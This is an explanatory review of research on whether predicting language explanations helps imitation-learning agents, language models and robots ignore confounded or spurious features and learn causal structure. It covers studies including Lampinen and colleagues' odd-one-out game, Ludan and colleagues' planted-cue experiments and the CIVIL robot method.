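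How reliable an explainer must be to help depends on what the agent would do without one. Suppose an annotator picks one feature and names it throughout training, and that a wrong explanation always prevents the intended choice, which is the worst case. If the expert cares about colour, the annotator has to be right at least 58% of the time for explanations to help on average (55.4 divided by 95.5). If the expert cares about texture, 18% is enough, because the agent would seldom have chosen by texture anyway. These numbers come from one small game, but the reasoning applies elsewhere. Explanations help most, and wrong ones do the least harm, when the expert relies on a feature that the agent would otherwise overlook.

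The argument applies when the explanations consistently name the wrong feature and the demonstrations are perfectly confounded. If even a few demonstrations broke the correlation, the imitation loss would favour the expert's real rule, while the explanations would still favour the wrong one. The 2023 experiment doesn't show which rule the agent would then learn. It also doesn't cover an annotator who names colour in some episodes and shape in others.

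Lampinen makes a similar point in the slides, cautioning that explanations might overcome confounding only if they are "present and accurate, which is far from guaranteed". Explanations simply make the features they mention salient, according to another slide, so they can just as easily draw attention to the wrong feature.

### Since 2023

No other group appears to have published a replication of the imitation result as of December 2026. The 2023 experiment partly replicates the 2022 one using a different learning method, but it came from an overlapping team and used the same game. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since the game's code is public and all the experiments in the 2023 paper, including those with language models, took about 450 hours on Google's AI chips. An independent group could add imitators trained without explanations and run far more than three seeds.

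*Thought Cloning* (2023) describes agents that imitate a demonstrator's thoughts, expressed in words, as well as the actions. They outperformed ordinary behavioural cloning in environments harder than those in training, at every difficulty level tested. In *Improving Long-Horizon Imitation Through Instruction Prediction* (2023), imitators that predicted instructions as an auxiliary task generalised better to unseen tasks when they had few demonstrations. Neither result shows which of several confounded features an agent has learned to use. Dai and colleagues address confounded features, but their robots don't learn to predict language.

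The closest later experiment, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), uses language models. The researchers first trained each model on documents describing one of two motives, following a charter of rules or maximising profit. They then fine-tuned the models on shipping decisions that fitted both motives equally well. When the motives later conflicted, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and one trained on the profit documents chose the profitable option 92% of the time.

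## Can explanations help an imitator discover the cause for itself?

An agent trained on explanations that always name shape will keep choosing by shape even when the correct choice depends on colour. It might do better if it learned how to find out which feature matters, which requires demonstrations in which the expert starts without the answer, experiments, and then acts on the results. In their 2023 paper, Lampinen and colleagues ask whether an agent could "learn to be a scientist by only reading a textbook" and then run successful experiments.

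### Test everything, then act

Watching a system is often not enough to tell what causes what. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) give a simple example in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*. In a chain, A affects B and B affects C, while in a fork, B affects both A and C. The two can produce identical correlations, but changing A directly changes C only in the chain.

Lampinen and colleagues consider a system of n variables whose causal links never loop back on themselves. The agent sees the value of every variable, can set any of them, and later receives a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible. The expert's demonstrations have two parts:

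do(X₁ = x₁), …, do(Xₙ = xₙ), followed by the best actions for the goal

Here "do" means that the expert forces a variable to take a value. The expert follows the same routine on every system, so an imitator should be able to repeat it on a system it has never seen. By the end, the agent has seen what happens when each variable changes, which is enough to work out the causal structure. Behavioural cloning can teach the last step, choosing the right action from those results, because the agent has now observed everything the expert used to make the choice.

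The argument assumes that the agent can intervene at test time and that the routine is thorough enough to reveal the structure. If two variables have an effect only in combination, for instance, the expert has to test them together. The demonstrations must also cover varied structures, or the agent could memorise the final action.

The expert can't rely on hidden knowledge either. Pedro Ortega and colleagues had concluded in earlier theoretical work that demonstrations alone are generally not enough to train an agent to imitate an expert when a hidden factor is involved. An expert who uncovers the factor in full view of the learner avoids this problem. But this argument shows only that success isn't ruled out in principle. Whether a network generalises the second step to unfamiliar results has to be tested by experiment.

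### A link that was missing from training

Lampinen and colleagues tested this with five variables, A to E, and no explanations. Every episode had a new causal graph with new link strengths. The agent had five steps to experiment, and in each step it could set one variable to −4 or 4. It then received a goal variable to maximise. The expert started with a random variable, worked through the rest in order, and then chose the best action.

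In all 1,277 training graph structures, D had no direct or indirect effect on E, although the two could be correlated through a common cause. In the test graphs, the strongest influence on E ran through D. The network had separate inputs and outputs for each variable, so nothing in its design suggested that D could do what A or B had done in training.

The agent still earned close to the maximum reward, including when the best action was to set D itself. Its choices also matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any of four simpler rules. Two of these rules relied on correlations, a third repeated the action that had produced the highest value, and the fourth picked the variable with the largest effect and reversed the direction if that effect was negative.

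A small example with invented numbers shows why the last two rules can fail. Suppose there is no noise and E equals 1.5 × D + 0.5 × A, except that negative totals shrink to a fifth of their size, as they did in the experiment. The agent tests each variable while keeping the other at zero. If it tests D at −4 and A at 4, E is −1.2 in the first test and 2 in the second. Both rules would set A to 4. The best action is to set D to 4, which would raise E to 6, but the agent hasn't tried it.

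The experiments at test time were essential. Without experiments in either training or testing, the agents did much worse, and watching the system without touching it helped only a little. Reducing the variety of training to 428 structures made the agents generalise less well, and with 195 they did poorly and began to overfit. Agents trained only on linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on nonlinear ones.

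These agents copied a way of testing rather than inventing one. In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered. The agent learned to test exactly those five, even in combinations absent from training, but it still had the cue to identify them.

### The reply to Pearl

An argument by Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the modern mathematics of causation, seems to rule this out. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (Pearl, 2018) sorts questions into three levels. Association concerns what one observation reveals about another, intervention concerns what would happen if we acted, and counterfactuals concern what would have happened if we had acted differently. Data from one level can't answer questions at a higher one, so "interventional expressions cannot be inferred from passive observations alone",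 however large the dataset. Pearl adds that a better training objective doesn't help if the system makes "no reference to the world outside the data".

Lampinen and colleagues reply that passive data need not be observational. A passive learner doesn't choose its data, but someone else may have intervened to produce them. For example, a scientific paper reports experimental results to readers who didn't run the experiment. The text used to train language models contains many reports of interventions, including accounts of people fixing broken software. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations could even serve as Pearl's reference to the world outside the data.

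This does not contradict Pearl's formal result, and the agents that could only watch illustrate it well. But the result does not imply that any system trained on fixed data is limited to association. The suggestion about explanations is more speculative, because explanations are also part of the data, and a wrong explanation of the world can be worded as confidently as a right one.

Pearl has since moved some way towards this view. In *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Mackenzie (2023) asked whether machine learning was still confined to the lowest level. Pearl replied that the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text", and text can describe interventions and counterfactuals. But Pearl said that ChatGPT had no causal model and would not apply a solution to a new problem with the same structure. Pearl also holds that agents trained by reinforcement learning can't infer anything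 about a move they haven't tried. The five-variable agent, which was trained by imitation, is a modest counterexample. It agreed with the expert more often than with the rule of repeating the best action so far, which suggests that it sometimes chose settings it had not tested.

In a newer theoretical objection, Roy and Parbhoo prove that fine-tuning and prompting can't reliably distinguish causal graphs whose observational data look almost the same. Their proof assumes that a network's internal features barely change during training, whereas auxiliary prediction is meant to work by changing them. Their remedy, too, is to ask about interventions, but a separate calculation outside the model chooses between the graphs.

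### Experiments with objects

The five-variable agent received each variable as a number, but in a harder version of the odd-one-out game, the agent had to find the relevant relations in an image. In each episode, one feature (colour, shape or texture) is correct, and the agent can't see which. For three trials, it can experiment with a magic wand that changes one feature of an object. If it makes one object the only square, picks it up and receives a reward, the correct feature must be shape. In the fourth trial, it has no wand and faces objects that are each odd in a different way. This trial resembles the deconfounded test, except that it has a right answer, which the agent could have discovered in the earlier trials.

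The agents again copied the expert program and predicted explanations during training. After a successful test, an explanation might read "correct, the latent feature is shape, and this object is uniquely square." Each explanation stated what the latest experiment had revealed. The agents couldn't learn a fixed preference for shape from these sentences, because the correct feature varied between episodes.

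Lampinen and colleagues tested two kinds of generalisation. They first held back about a fifth of the possible combinations of features, and the agents did as well on these as on familiar ones. The researchers did not find this especially surprising, as the split was simple.

The other test used harder starting layouts. In the easy layouts, the agent can change an object and then pick up that same object, but in the hard ones it has to pick up a different object. For example, if two objects are red and two are green, turning one red object green leaves the other red object as the odd one out. During training, at most two of the three features had a hard layout in any episode. The agents also succeeded when all three features had hard layouts.

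Without explanation prediction, the agents did significantly worse in both tests, but they also did worse on the training tasks. An agent that hasn't learned to run the experiments can hardly apply them to a new layout, so the comparison shows that explanations helped agents learn the procedure, but not that they improved generalisation beyond that.

Explanations mattered here, although the five-variable agents managed without any. One plausible reason is that the expert spends most of an episode walking, so few of the recorded actions depend on which feature is correct, and most of the imitation loss comes from navigation. The explanation names the feature, which gives the encoder a direct training signal for representing it. However, the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the experiments don't separate this possible cause from the others.

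### Four examples in a prompt

Lampinen and colleagues also turned the game into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. They put four complete games in its prompt and had it play a fifth, without training it further.

In one example game, the expert starts with three identical white striped squares and turns one pink. Choosing the pink square earns nothing, so, according to the explanation, "the rewarding dimension must not be color." The expert then tests shape, which succeeds, and texture, which fails. The last trial offers a solid purple ellipse, a solid green trapezoid and a striped green ellipse. The reasoning given is that unique shapes earn rewards and only one object is a trapezoid, so the trapezoid is the one to choose.

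The correct feature in the four examples was always one of the same two, and in the test it was the third. If texture was held out, every example showed the expert trying texture and failing, so the model could easily have learned that texture never matters. The researchers repeated the test with each feature held out in turn.

Chinchilla succeeded on the held-out feature only when the examples included explanations or reasoning, and it wrote its own at test time. Without them in the examples, it still had some success on the two familiar features, so explanations and reasoning helped most when the model had to go beyond its examples. Either one alone helped somewhat, but the combination was more reliable. A general instruction at the start of each game may also have helped. With both explanations and reasoning, the model stayed far above the 25% expected by chance when a fourth, irrelevant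 object appeared in the last trial.

The set-up was favourable because, for each condition, the researchers drew ten candidate prompts, tried each on 20 games involving the familiar features, and kept the best. In the main experiment, the expert always tested all three features, even after finding the right one. When the expert instead stopped as soon as it found the right one, the model's performance on held-out texture fell drastically, at least with only four examples. Because the expert tested texture last, the examples no longer showed it testing texture or failing more than once.

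### What later models can do

The 2023 Chinchilla result comes from prompting, so it doesn't show what a model would learn if it were trained on the same games. Prompting and training can have different effects even with the same demonstrations. *EVOLvE* (2024) studies language models that choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. Fine-tuned models had a win rate of 65.6 when the expert's records listed every action and reward, and 28.3 when the records gave summaries. Models that saw the records as examples in a prompt did better with summaries.

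In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), models fine-tuned on 32,000 records of an expert that explores did about as well as the expert on simple problems of this kind, whether or not the records included written reasoning. As with the five variables, imitation was enough when the task was simple and the relevant quantities were easy to see. The researchers expect reasoning to help in more complex tasks.

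More recent models can often experiment without any demonstrations in the prompt. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave six models a machine that certain objects switch on, and let them choose which objects to test. In the harder condition, the machine needed two particular objects at once. GPT-5 identified both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials, and the weakest model did so in 1 of 24. Of the 51 people tested, 34 identified both. In the easier condition, where either object was enough, GPT-5 succeeded every time.

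A model may also act well without working out the cause. In *CausaLab*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict a property of a crystal and to state the causal graph behind it. With six variables and no experiments, GPT-5.2 predicted correctly 92% of the time but scored only 0.47 out of 1 for recovering the causal links. When it could also run its own experiments, its accuracy fell to 80%, but its score for the links rose to 0.80. Lampinen and colleagues scored their agents on actions and rewards, so their near-optimal agents could also have had an incomplete understanding of the causal graph.

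Yang and colleagues found that models often stopped too early. Both successful and failed runs left about half of the permitted experiments unused, and the failed ones tended to end with a theory that contradicted the model's own data. Asking GPT-5-mini to check its theory against the data before answering raised its accuracy on four-variable problems from 48% to 60%. Neither this study nor Samiei and colleagues' compares demonstrations with and without explanations, so neither shows whether a current model would still need the explanations that Chinchilla needed.

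### Where the argument stops

Lampinen and colleagues list several limits of their experiments. The causal structures were small and had no feedback loops, which are common in real systems. The agents had few experiments to choose from, and their networks were built with the right number of inputs and outputs for the task.

They also expect actively trained agents to develop more robust strategies than agents that only imitate. Their study includes no actively trained agents, but other work makes the expectation reasonable. In *Amortized Active Causal Induction with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Annadani, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used rewards to train a network to choose interventions. The network coped with systems that had more variables than those in training, and with types of intervention it had never used.

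Choosing its own tests can also help a learner while it is working out the cause. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, found that GPT-4o worked out hidden rules better when it chose its own tests than when it received the results of tests chosen in another run. People showed a similar pattern in the harder condition of Samiei and colleagues' study. Of those who ran their own tests, 69% identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched the same tests. The agents in the 2023 study watched an expert investigate other systems but ran their own tests on the new one, so that result doesn't contradict these findings.

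A more practical obstacle is that people who record demonstrations usually know the task already and have no reason to experiment. A driver doesn't brake to find out what the dashboard light does, and an expert who picks up red squares never tries a blue one to see if it counts. An agent that had learned to experiment would also need to know the result of each test. In the odd-one-out game, the agent learned the result immediately from its reward. A robot that reached for the blue square would need someone to tell it whether that was right.

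## What makes an explanation useful to the learner?

The agents in the odd-one-out game had to predict short, accurate sentences about what they had just done. In 2022, Lampinen and colleagues varied these conditions to see which mattered, usually with two or three training runs per variation. All of these agents learned from rewards. In their 2023 work on imitation, they repeated the deconfounded test and the comparison between agents with and without explanations, but none of the variations described here.

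Unlike the deconfounded test, the variations measured how well agents learned the standard game or the version with experiments, and none used confounded training. They therefore show what helps an agent learn a hard feature, which may not be what makes it prefer one of several features that fit equally well.

### Predicting the words or reading them

Agents that only received the explanations as an extra input did no better than agents without explanations. Agents that both received and predicted the explanations did worse than agents that only predicted them.

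The training objective can account for both results. When the explanation is an input, training scores only the action, so the agent can ignore the explanation whenever the image is enough. When the explanation is a target, ignoring it increases the loss. In the earlier example with three shapes, an encoder that kept only colour had an explanation loss of 1.10. If that agent also receives the word "square" as an input, its explanation head can copy the word, and the loss falls to 0 without any change to the encoder. Lampinen and colleagues suspect this kind of copying, but they did not try to prevent it by showing the agent each explanation one step after its prediction.

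The same reasoning should apply to imitators, whose loss also scores only the action. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) provides related evidence from supervised learning. Hase and Bansal trained a language model to judge whether one number occurred more often than another in a sequence of 20 numbers. Each sequence had two candidate pairs of numbers, and a marker showed which pair to count. The explanation listed both pairs. When the model could look up explanations from its training set, its accuracy rose from below 65% to about 98%.

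Hase and Bansal then made the two pairs perfectly correlated in training, so that counting either one gave the right answer. In the test, the pairs could disagree, and the explanations no longer helped the model choose the correct one, even when a perfect look-up supplied the relevant explanation every time. Accuracy stayed at or below 75%, a level the model could reach without identifying which pair mattered. The model could fit the training data without learning to combine the marker with the explanation. It did learn to combine them when the correlation was less than perfect.

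Explanations that listed only the correct pair also failed, even when the two pairs were uncorrelated. Hase and Bansal point out that these explanations only added two more numbers to the end of the model's input sequence. They conclude that explanations can help a model choose between equally predictive features only if it can already interpret them, and they expect language models to acquire some of that ability in pretraining.

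Hase and Bansal recommend using explanations as inputs, whereas the odd-one-out agents benefited only from explanations as targets. Both results are plausible because the tasks differ. In the number task, the explanation supplied a fact that the model struggled to work out, and the model could look it up again at test time. In the odd-one-out game, the image already showed every shape and texture, but the agent failed to use them.

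### Comments on what the agent has just done

An explanation normally appeared when the agent stood beside an object or had just chosen one. In one variation, Lampinen and colleagues instead showed the agent a random explanation from those possible in the current room, on about a tenth of its steps, whatever it was doing. In the standard game, these agents eventually performed about as well as agents given ordinary explanations but learned much more slowly.

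Another group of agents had to predict sentences that mentioned randomly chosen features, which might not match anything in the room. These agents did no better than agents without explanations, so predicting structured text is not useful in itself, at least in this game.

The version with experiments was harder to learn without ordinary explanations. Agents given them chose correctly in 96.9% of the easier final trials and 90.5% of the harder ones. Agents without explanations chose correctly in 24.0% and 24.6%, about the same as random choice. Agents whose explanations described the right room but were unrelated to their actions did not learn this version at all.

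This finding is hard to apply to imitation learning, because an explanation of a recorded action is about the expert's choice, not the imitator's. If much of the benefit comes from learning why one's own choice was wrong, an imitator would miss it, since the recordings contain few of the expert's mistakes and none of the imitator's. Nobody has tested imitators with explanations that ignore the expert's action.

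### Before the choice or after it

Lampinen and colleagues call the descriptions of nearby objects "property explanations" and the reasons given after a choice "reward explanations". They also trained agents on each kind alone, with two runs per condition.

In the standard two-dimensional game, agents could learn from either property or reward explanations alone, though they learned substantially faster with both. In a three-dimensional version, where the agent looked around a room and often had to compare objects from memory, property explanations alone worked about as well as both together. Reward explanations alone were less effective but still better than none. Agents with both kinds were right 92.7% of the time, compared with 29.5% for agents with neither. Property explanations may have been more effective here because describing an object when the agent encounters it helps the agent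 store the features it will need later.

The pattern reversed on the harder levels of the version with experiments. Agents given only property explanations learned nothing, agents given only reward explanations learned something, and only agents given both mastered the task in the time available.

These results help to separate the effect of naming a feature from the effect of giving a reason. A property explanation contains no reason, yet it was sufficient in the standard game, so much of the benefit there could come from the names alone. In the version with experiments, no description of an object could reveal which feature mattered, but the reward explanation did by connecting the result of a test to the feature responsible. An imitator might show the same difference, but the 2023 experiments always used the explanations together.

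How long the agent spends on an explanation seems to matter less. Agents normally had up to 16 steps to predict each reward explanation. Cutting this to one step slowed learning only slightly in the two-dimensional game.

### A few words against a whole image

Explanations may help only because they give the agent more to learn from. Image reconstruction is a good test of this idea, because an agent that must redraw what it sees has far more to predict. Each image in the two-dimensional game had 99 × 99 pixels in three colour channels, or 29,403 values. A full property explanation identifies one of 5,016 combinations of colour, shape, texture and position, or about 12 bits.

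Predicting the 12 bits of explanation helped agents more than reconstructing images did. Agents that reconstructed images without explanations reached the 61.9% reported earlier. Agents that predicted explanations without reconstructing images did about as well as agents that did both.

The reconstruction loss probably explains part of this. It averages the error over all pixels, and one object fills a single 9 × 9 tile, or 0.8% of the image, so blurring the object's texture barely increases the loss. In the sentence about that object, texture is one of only four features to get right. Also, a red triangle and a blue one require different pixels but share the word "triangle", so predicting the word encourages the encoder to represent what they have in common.

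In another variation, agents spent half their episodes learning the features through a simpler task, in which they received a word such as "red" and had to fetch the matching object. This hardly helped them with the odd-one-out game, even when each task had its own action head. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that explanations work better because agents receive them when the features matter for the task they are doing.

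Explanations also made no difference when the agent didn't need them. Agents learned just as quickly without explanations when only position or colour could be relevant, but explanations still sped up learning considerably when only shape or texture could be relevant.

The imitators of 2023 did without reconstruction. Whether it could replace explanations for them is untested.

### Planted cues in text

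Text classification resembles behavioural cloning more than reinforcement learning does, because the model learns to predict a recorded answer from an input. Unlike behavioural cloning, it involves no sequence of actions, so a model's mistakes don't lead it into unfamiliar situations. In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) used text classification to test whether explanations make models rely less on shortcuts that the researchers had planted. Their main model was the largest GPT-3, which is now several generations old.

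From each of four sets of two-answer questions with human-written explanations, they selected 1,000 training examples in which an irrelevant cue perfectly predicted the answer. For instance, every true claim might be longer than the median and every false one shorter. The other cues were whether the first verb was in the present tense, whether the first noun was plural, and which of two automatically generated clusters the text belonged to. They fine-tuned one model to give only the answer and another to write an explanation before the answer. The test examples came from the original data, where the cue did not reliably predict the answer.

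The table shows the percentage of correct answers, with the results for the planted cues averaged over all four.

| Task | No planted cue: answer only | No planted cue: explanation first | Planted cue: answer only | Planted cue: explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more plausible sentence (ComVE) | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 |
| Judge whether a claim is true (CREAK) | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 |
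| Judge whether one sentence follows from another (e-SNLI) | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 |
| Judge whether a post is offensive (SBIC) | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 |

Explanations helped most on tasks where the planted cue most harmed the model's performance. In ComVE, the model barely used the cue, so explanations had little to correct. Across the four tasks, the average correlation between the model's answers and the cue fell from 0.384 to 0.167 with explanations, so the models still relied on the cue, but less.

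Ludan and colleagues also varied how well one cue in e-SNLI predicted the answer. Explanations began to help only when the correlation exceeded about 0.8. When the researchers increased the training set from 1,000 examples to 4,000, accuracy with a perfectly correlated cue fell from 61.4% to 58.8% for the answer-only model but rose from 79.8% to 87.6% for the model with explanations.

This seems to contradict Ross and colleagues' finding that reasons helped their models mainly when the training set was small. But the shortcuts in their data were imperfect, so a larger training set also contained more evidence against them. With a perfect cue, more training data adds no such evidence. This difference could plausibly explain the apparent conflict, but that has not been tested, and the studies also differed in their models and in whether the explanation came before or after the answer.

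### Larger models

Writing an explanation is a task in itself, and small models do it badly. The next table gives the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the GPT-3 models learned to explain. The averages come from Ludan and colleagues' detailed results for the four tasks and four cues.

| Model | Parameters | Change with no planted cue | Change with a planted cue |
|---|---|---|---|
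| Ada | 2.7 billion | −13.2 | +1.8 |
| Babbage | 6.7 billion | −6.4 | +5.1 |
| Curie | 13 billion | −5.1 | +8.4 |
| Davinci | 175 billion | −1.8 | +6.3 |

The penalty for learning to explain falls steadily with model size, but the benefit peaks at Curie, so the results only partly support Ludan and colleagues' conclusion that larger models benefit more. Davinci, which is larger than Curie, may have had less to gain because it already relied less on the cues. Without explanations, the average correlation between its answers and the cue was 0.384, compared with 0.728 for Ada.

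Two much smaller models, T5 and BART, usually became less accurate when they learned to explain, even with a planted cue. On e-SNLI, T5's accuracy fell from 68.2% to 45.2%, which is below chance. Its answers correlated less with the cue, but so would random answers. Ross and colleagues likewise found that, within each model family, the larger model generally gained more robustness from reasons.

### Who writes the explanation, and whether it fits

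People had written the explanations in these datasets, but Ludan and colleagues found that a model could write most of them. They gave GPT-3 ten human-written examples and had it explain the remaining answers. Training on these explanations raised accuracy under a planted cue by 8.3 points in CREAK and 10.1 in e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations. GPT-3 received the correct answer each time, so it only had to justify it. It also had not been fine-tuned on the skewed data, so there was no particular reason for its explanations to mention the planted cue. A model that had already learned the shortcut might write less useful explanations.

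To test whether the content mattered, Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations between examples with the same answer. In CREAK and e-SNLI, these mismatched explanations still raised accuracy by 2.9 points on average, compared with 10.3 for the proper ones. The researchers suggest that even an irrelevant explanation might distract the model from the cue. But with the cluster cue, the correlation between cue and answer became negative (−0.43 in CREAK and −0.30 in e-SNLI), so the models tended to answer against the cue rather than ignore it.

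Ross and colleagues found no such benefit when they shuffled the reasons for a BART model trained on 1,000 examples. Proper reasons raised its accuracy by 2.0 points on questions where the shortcuts fail, and shuffled ones lowered it by 2.5 points. Ludan and colleagues kept the shuffled reasons with matching answers. Ross and colleagues don't describe doing this, which could account for the difference. In both studies, most or all of the benefit depended on the explanation fitting the example.

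An explanation can fit the question and still not help the learner. Ross and colleagues also used questions such as where to get a dog, with answers including "pet store", "park" and "rug". Training on explanations of why the right answer was correct raised accuracy on the hard questions by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other answers were wrong lowered it by 3.7 points, and a mixture of both lowered it by 1.7. These differences are small relative to the variation between runs, but shortening the longer explanations did not turn the losses into gains. Knowing that a rug is a floor covering does little to explain why a pet store is the right answer. In the odd-one-out game, by contrast, even an explanation of a wrong choice named the features that the agent had to compare.

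### Studies that found no benefit

Hase and Bansal review four studies, published between 2018 and 2020, in which language models learned to produce explanations as well as answers. None found that producing explanations improved task performance. Lampinen and colleagues later attributed this finding to Hase and Bansal, whose own experiments used explanations only as inputs.

In the same experiments, looking up explanations made no significant difference on real data, either in e-SNLI or in TACRED and SemEval, two datasets about relations between people and things. With the full e-SNLI training set, accuracy was 91.1% without explanations and 91.4% with them. TACRED and SemEval had fewer than 400 explanations between them. Doubling the TACRED training examples from 5,000 to 10,000, without explanations, raised accuracy by a statistically significant 1.3 points.

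Hase and Bansal suggest that a pretrained model may already contain the information an explanation would add. This fits the results on ordinary data, but not those with planted cues. GPT-3's accuracy on e-SNLI was 91.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 71.4% after training with a planted cue. When the model was also trained to explain, it recovered most of the loss. The pretrained model must therefore already have had the necessary information, which training with the cue had not required it to use.

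A better explanation is that the null results came from tests that couldn't reveal the benefit. An ordinary test set usually contains the same shortcuts as the training set, so a model doesn't score higher by giving them up. Ludan and colleagues' results directly support this. Without a planted cue, learning to explain changed GPT-3's accuracy by between −4.0 and +0.8 points, much like the earlier null results. On e-SNLI, it lowered accuracy by 2.4 points without a planted cue and raised it by 13.0 points with one.

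Silvia Tulli and colleagues tested explanations of actions in reinforcement learning in a 2020 pilot study, *Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations*. Lampinen and colleagues report that the explanations did not help the agent, which faced a small decision problem described in symbols, and suspect that they contained too little information about the structure of the task. Their own result with random sentences makes this plausible, but the problem's simplicity could also explain the null result. An agent that receives its situation as symbols doesn't have to learn to pick out shapes or textures from an image, and explanations didn't help the odd-one-out agents either when only easy features mattered. Giving the agent better explanations of the same problem would show which account is right.

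## Do explanations help robots ignore coincidences in a scene?

Dai and colleagues introduce CIVIL with the example of a robot arm learning to fetch a coffee cup. A bowl stands beside the cup in every demonstration, so the robot may learn to reach for the cup or for the spot beside the bowl. Both rules reproduce the recorded movements, but only the first still works if someone moves the bowl to the far end of the counter. Dai and colleagues report that existing methods could learn to focus on the bowl, and then failed when it was gone.

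A person teaching a robot may give only ten or twenty demonstrations, which is far too few for the robot to learn what a word means from scratch. CIVIL therefore filters the image with a model that has already learned what the words mean.

### Marking the cup

The teacher sticks small printed markers on the objects that matter, then steers the arm with a joystick while saying things like "pick up the cup". A camera reads the markers' positions during the demonstration. Afterwards, the teacher removes the markers, and software paints over them in the recorded images so that the robot doesn't learn to rely on them.

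CIVIL trains part of the encoder's output to match the markers' positions. It uses the words to select what the encoder sees, blacking out everything outside the boxes around the mentioned and marked objects. For anything without a marker, such as the colour of an indicator light, the encoder must learn from the demonstrated actions what to extract from the boxes.

The training loss is the sum of two parts:

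L = L_policy + L_explicit

L_policy is the imitation loss, computed on the masked images, and L_explicit penalises errors in the marker positions. A small transformer predicts the next action from the recent features and joint positions. In the coffee case, the mask hides the bowl during training, so the policy can't learn to reach beside it. A second encoder then learns to produce the same features from the full image, so the trained robot needs no markers or words.

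The experiments test the effect of naming a feature, because "pick up the cup" names the object that matters without giving a reason. Dai and colleagues still describe this as telling the robot *why*.

### How much data do extra features cost?

Dai and colleagues support their use of compact features with a proof about linear policies. In Proposition 1, they claim that the amount of data needed "varies exponentially with the dimensionality d of the features". But the method they analyse is least squares, for which the standard result is linear growth, and their own formulas also give linear growth.

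Let σ_φ² be the variance of each feature, σ_ε² the variance of the teacher's errors, and N the number of examples. Their proof gives each estimated weight a variance of σ_ε² / (N σ_φ²). With d weights, the total expected squared error for one component of the action is

d σ_ε² / (N σ_φ²)

To keep that below some limit δ, the teacher needs

N ≥ d σ_ε² / (δ σ_φ²)

Doubling the number of features therefore doubles the number of examples. The proof approximates a random matrix by its average. The exact calculation for normally distributed features has N − d − 1 in place of N, but the growth is still linear. If the two variances are equal and δ is 0.1, the teacher needs 111 examples for 10 features, 221 for 20 and 1,101 for 100.

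The exponential claim comes from measuring uncertainty as entropy. The proof's expression for the entropy of the weights works out as

(d/2) · ln(2πe σ_ε² / (N σ_φ²))

Dai and colleagues observe that the entropy falls with the logarithm of the number of examples, N, and rises in proportion to the number of features, d. They infer that N must grow exponentially with d to compensate. But d also multiplies the logarithm, so this does not follow. With equal variances, the entropy is zero at about 17 examples whatever the number of features. Beyond that point adding features *lowers* it, so entropy is a poor way to compare the errors of models with different numbers of weights.

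Compact features still reduce the amount of data needed, though by much less than the proposition implies. The mistake doesn't affect the argument about the bowl, because no number of demonstrations can show which of two objects matters if they always appear together.

### Blocks and a light bulb

The simulated experiments compared CIVIL with plain behavioural cloning and four other methods. BYOL learns features by matching altered copies of the same image, and CLIP supplies features from a pretrained vision-language model. VIOLA focuses on detected objects, and Task-VIOLA focuses on objects selected by a person. Dai and colleagues trained each method ten times at each number of demonstrations and tested each trained robot in 100 scenes.

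In the first task, the robot had to pick up a red block that was always on the left or right of the table in the demonstrations. With 120 demonstrations, CIVIL almost always succeeded when the block was in the middle, while the other methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. When the block was on the left or right, CIVIL succeeded more than 80% of the time and the other methods more than 50%.

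The gap is impressive, but the language explanations may have contributed little to it. The other objects were in random places during training, so the task tests whether the robot can handle new positions more than whether it can ignore coincidences. CIVIL also trained on an equal amount of extra data, made up of randomly arranged scenes with the relevant objects and their positions labelled but no demonstrated actions. Some of those scenes probably had the block in the middle. Dai and colleagues describe only one other method, BYOL, as using the extra images, and it didn't receive the positions.

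The second task comes much closer to isolating the effect of the verbal explanation. The robot had to open a drawer if a light bulb was on and move a sliding door if it was off. The drawer and door never changed place, so their marker positions carried no useful information, and CIVIL had no extra images. Only the explanation identified the bulb as relevant. CIVIL learned the task from 40 demonstrations and did significantly better than BYOL, CLIP, VIOLA and Task-VIOLA. Plain behavioural cloning also did well, with no significant difference from CIVIL. This surprised the researchers, who suggest that behavioural cloning benefited from having fewer features. The task therefore doesn't establish that explanations give an advantage over ordinary imitation.

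Even this was only a partial test of language. An expert listed the relevant objects and the simulator supplied exact boxes around them, so no model had to match words to an image.

In the third task, the bulb determined whether the robot should stack a red block on a blue or pink one, and the blue and pink blocks moved between scenes. CIVIL used both kinds of help, along with the extra images, and did significantly better than every other method.

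### A real cup and a real bowl

Dai and colleagues tested the coincidences themselves on a real arm, in four kitchen tasks:

| Task | Coincidence in every demonstration | Demonstrations | Test scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stir vegetables or scoop meat | A tomato can beside vegetables, a sauce bottle beside meat | 20 | 40 |
| Press a red button | A yellow cup behind the button | 10 | 9 |
| Pick up a cup | A bowl in front of the cup | 20 | 16 |
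| Pull a bowl to the centre | An aubergine in the bowl and a carrot in front of it | 20 | 24 |

The third task resembles the coffee case. The researchers placed the irrelevant objects at random in every test, so the coincidence no longer held even in the scenes they call "seen", where the target is in a familiar area. Averaged over three training runs, CIVIL did significantly better than both comparison methods on all four tasks.

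One of those methods, FiLM, feeds the teacher's words into the image network during training and testing. Its lower success rate fits the earlier evidence that agents tend to make poor use of language they receive only as an input. But CIVIL also had markers, so the comparison doesn't show that filtering caused the difference. Task-VIOLA succeeded less than 15% of the time on every task. It had to find the relevant objects while the arm was moving, and Dai and colleagues saw it lose track of the bowl as the gripper approached. It also used features from the whole image, which included the irrelevant objects.

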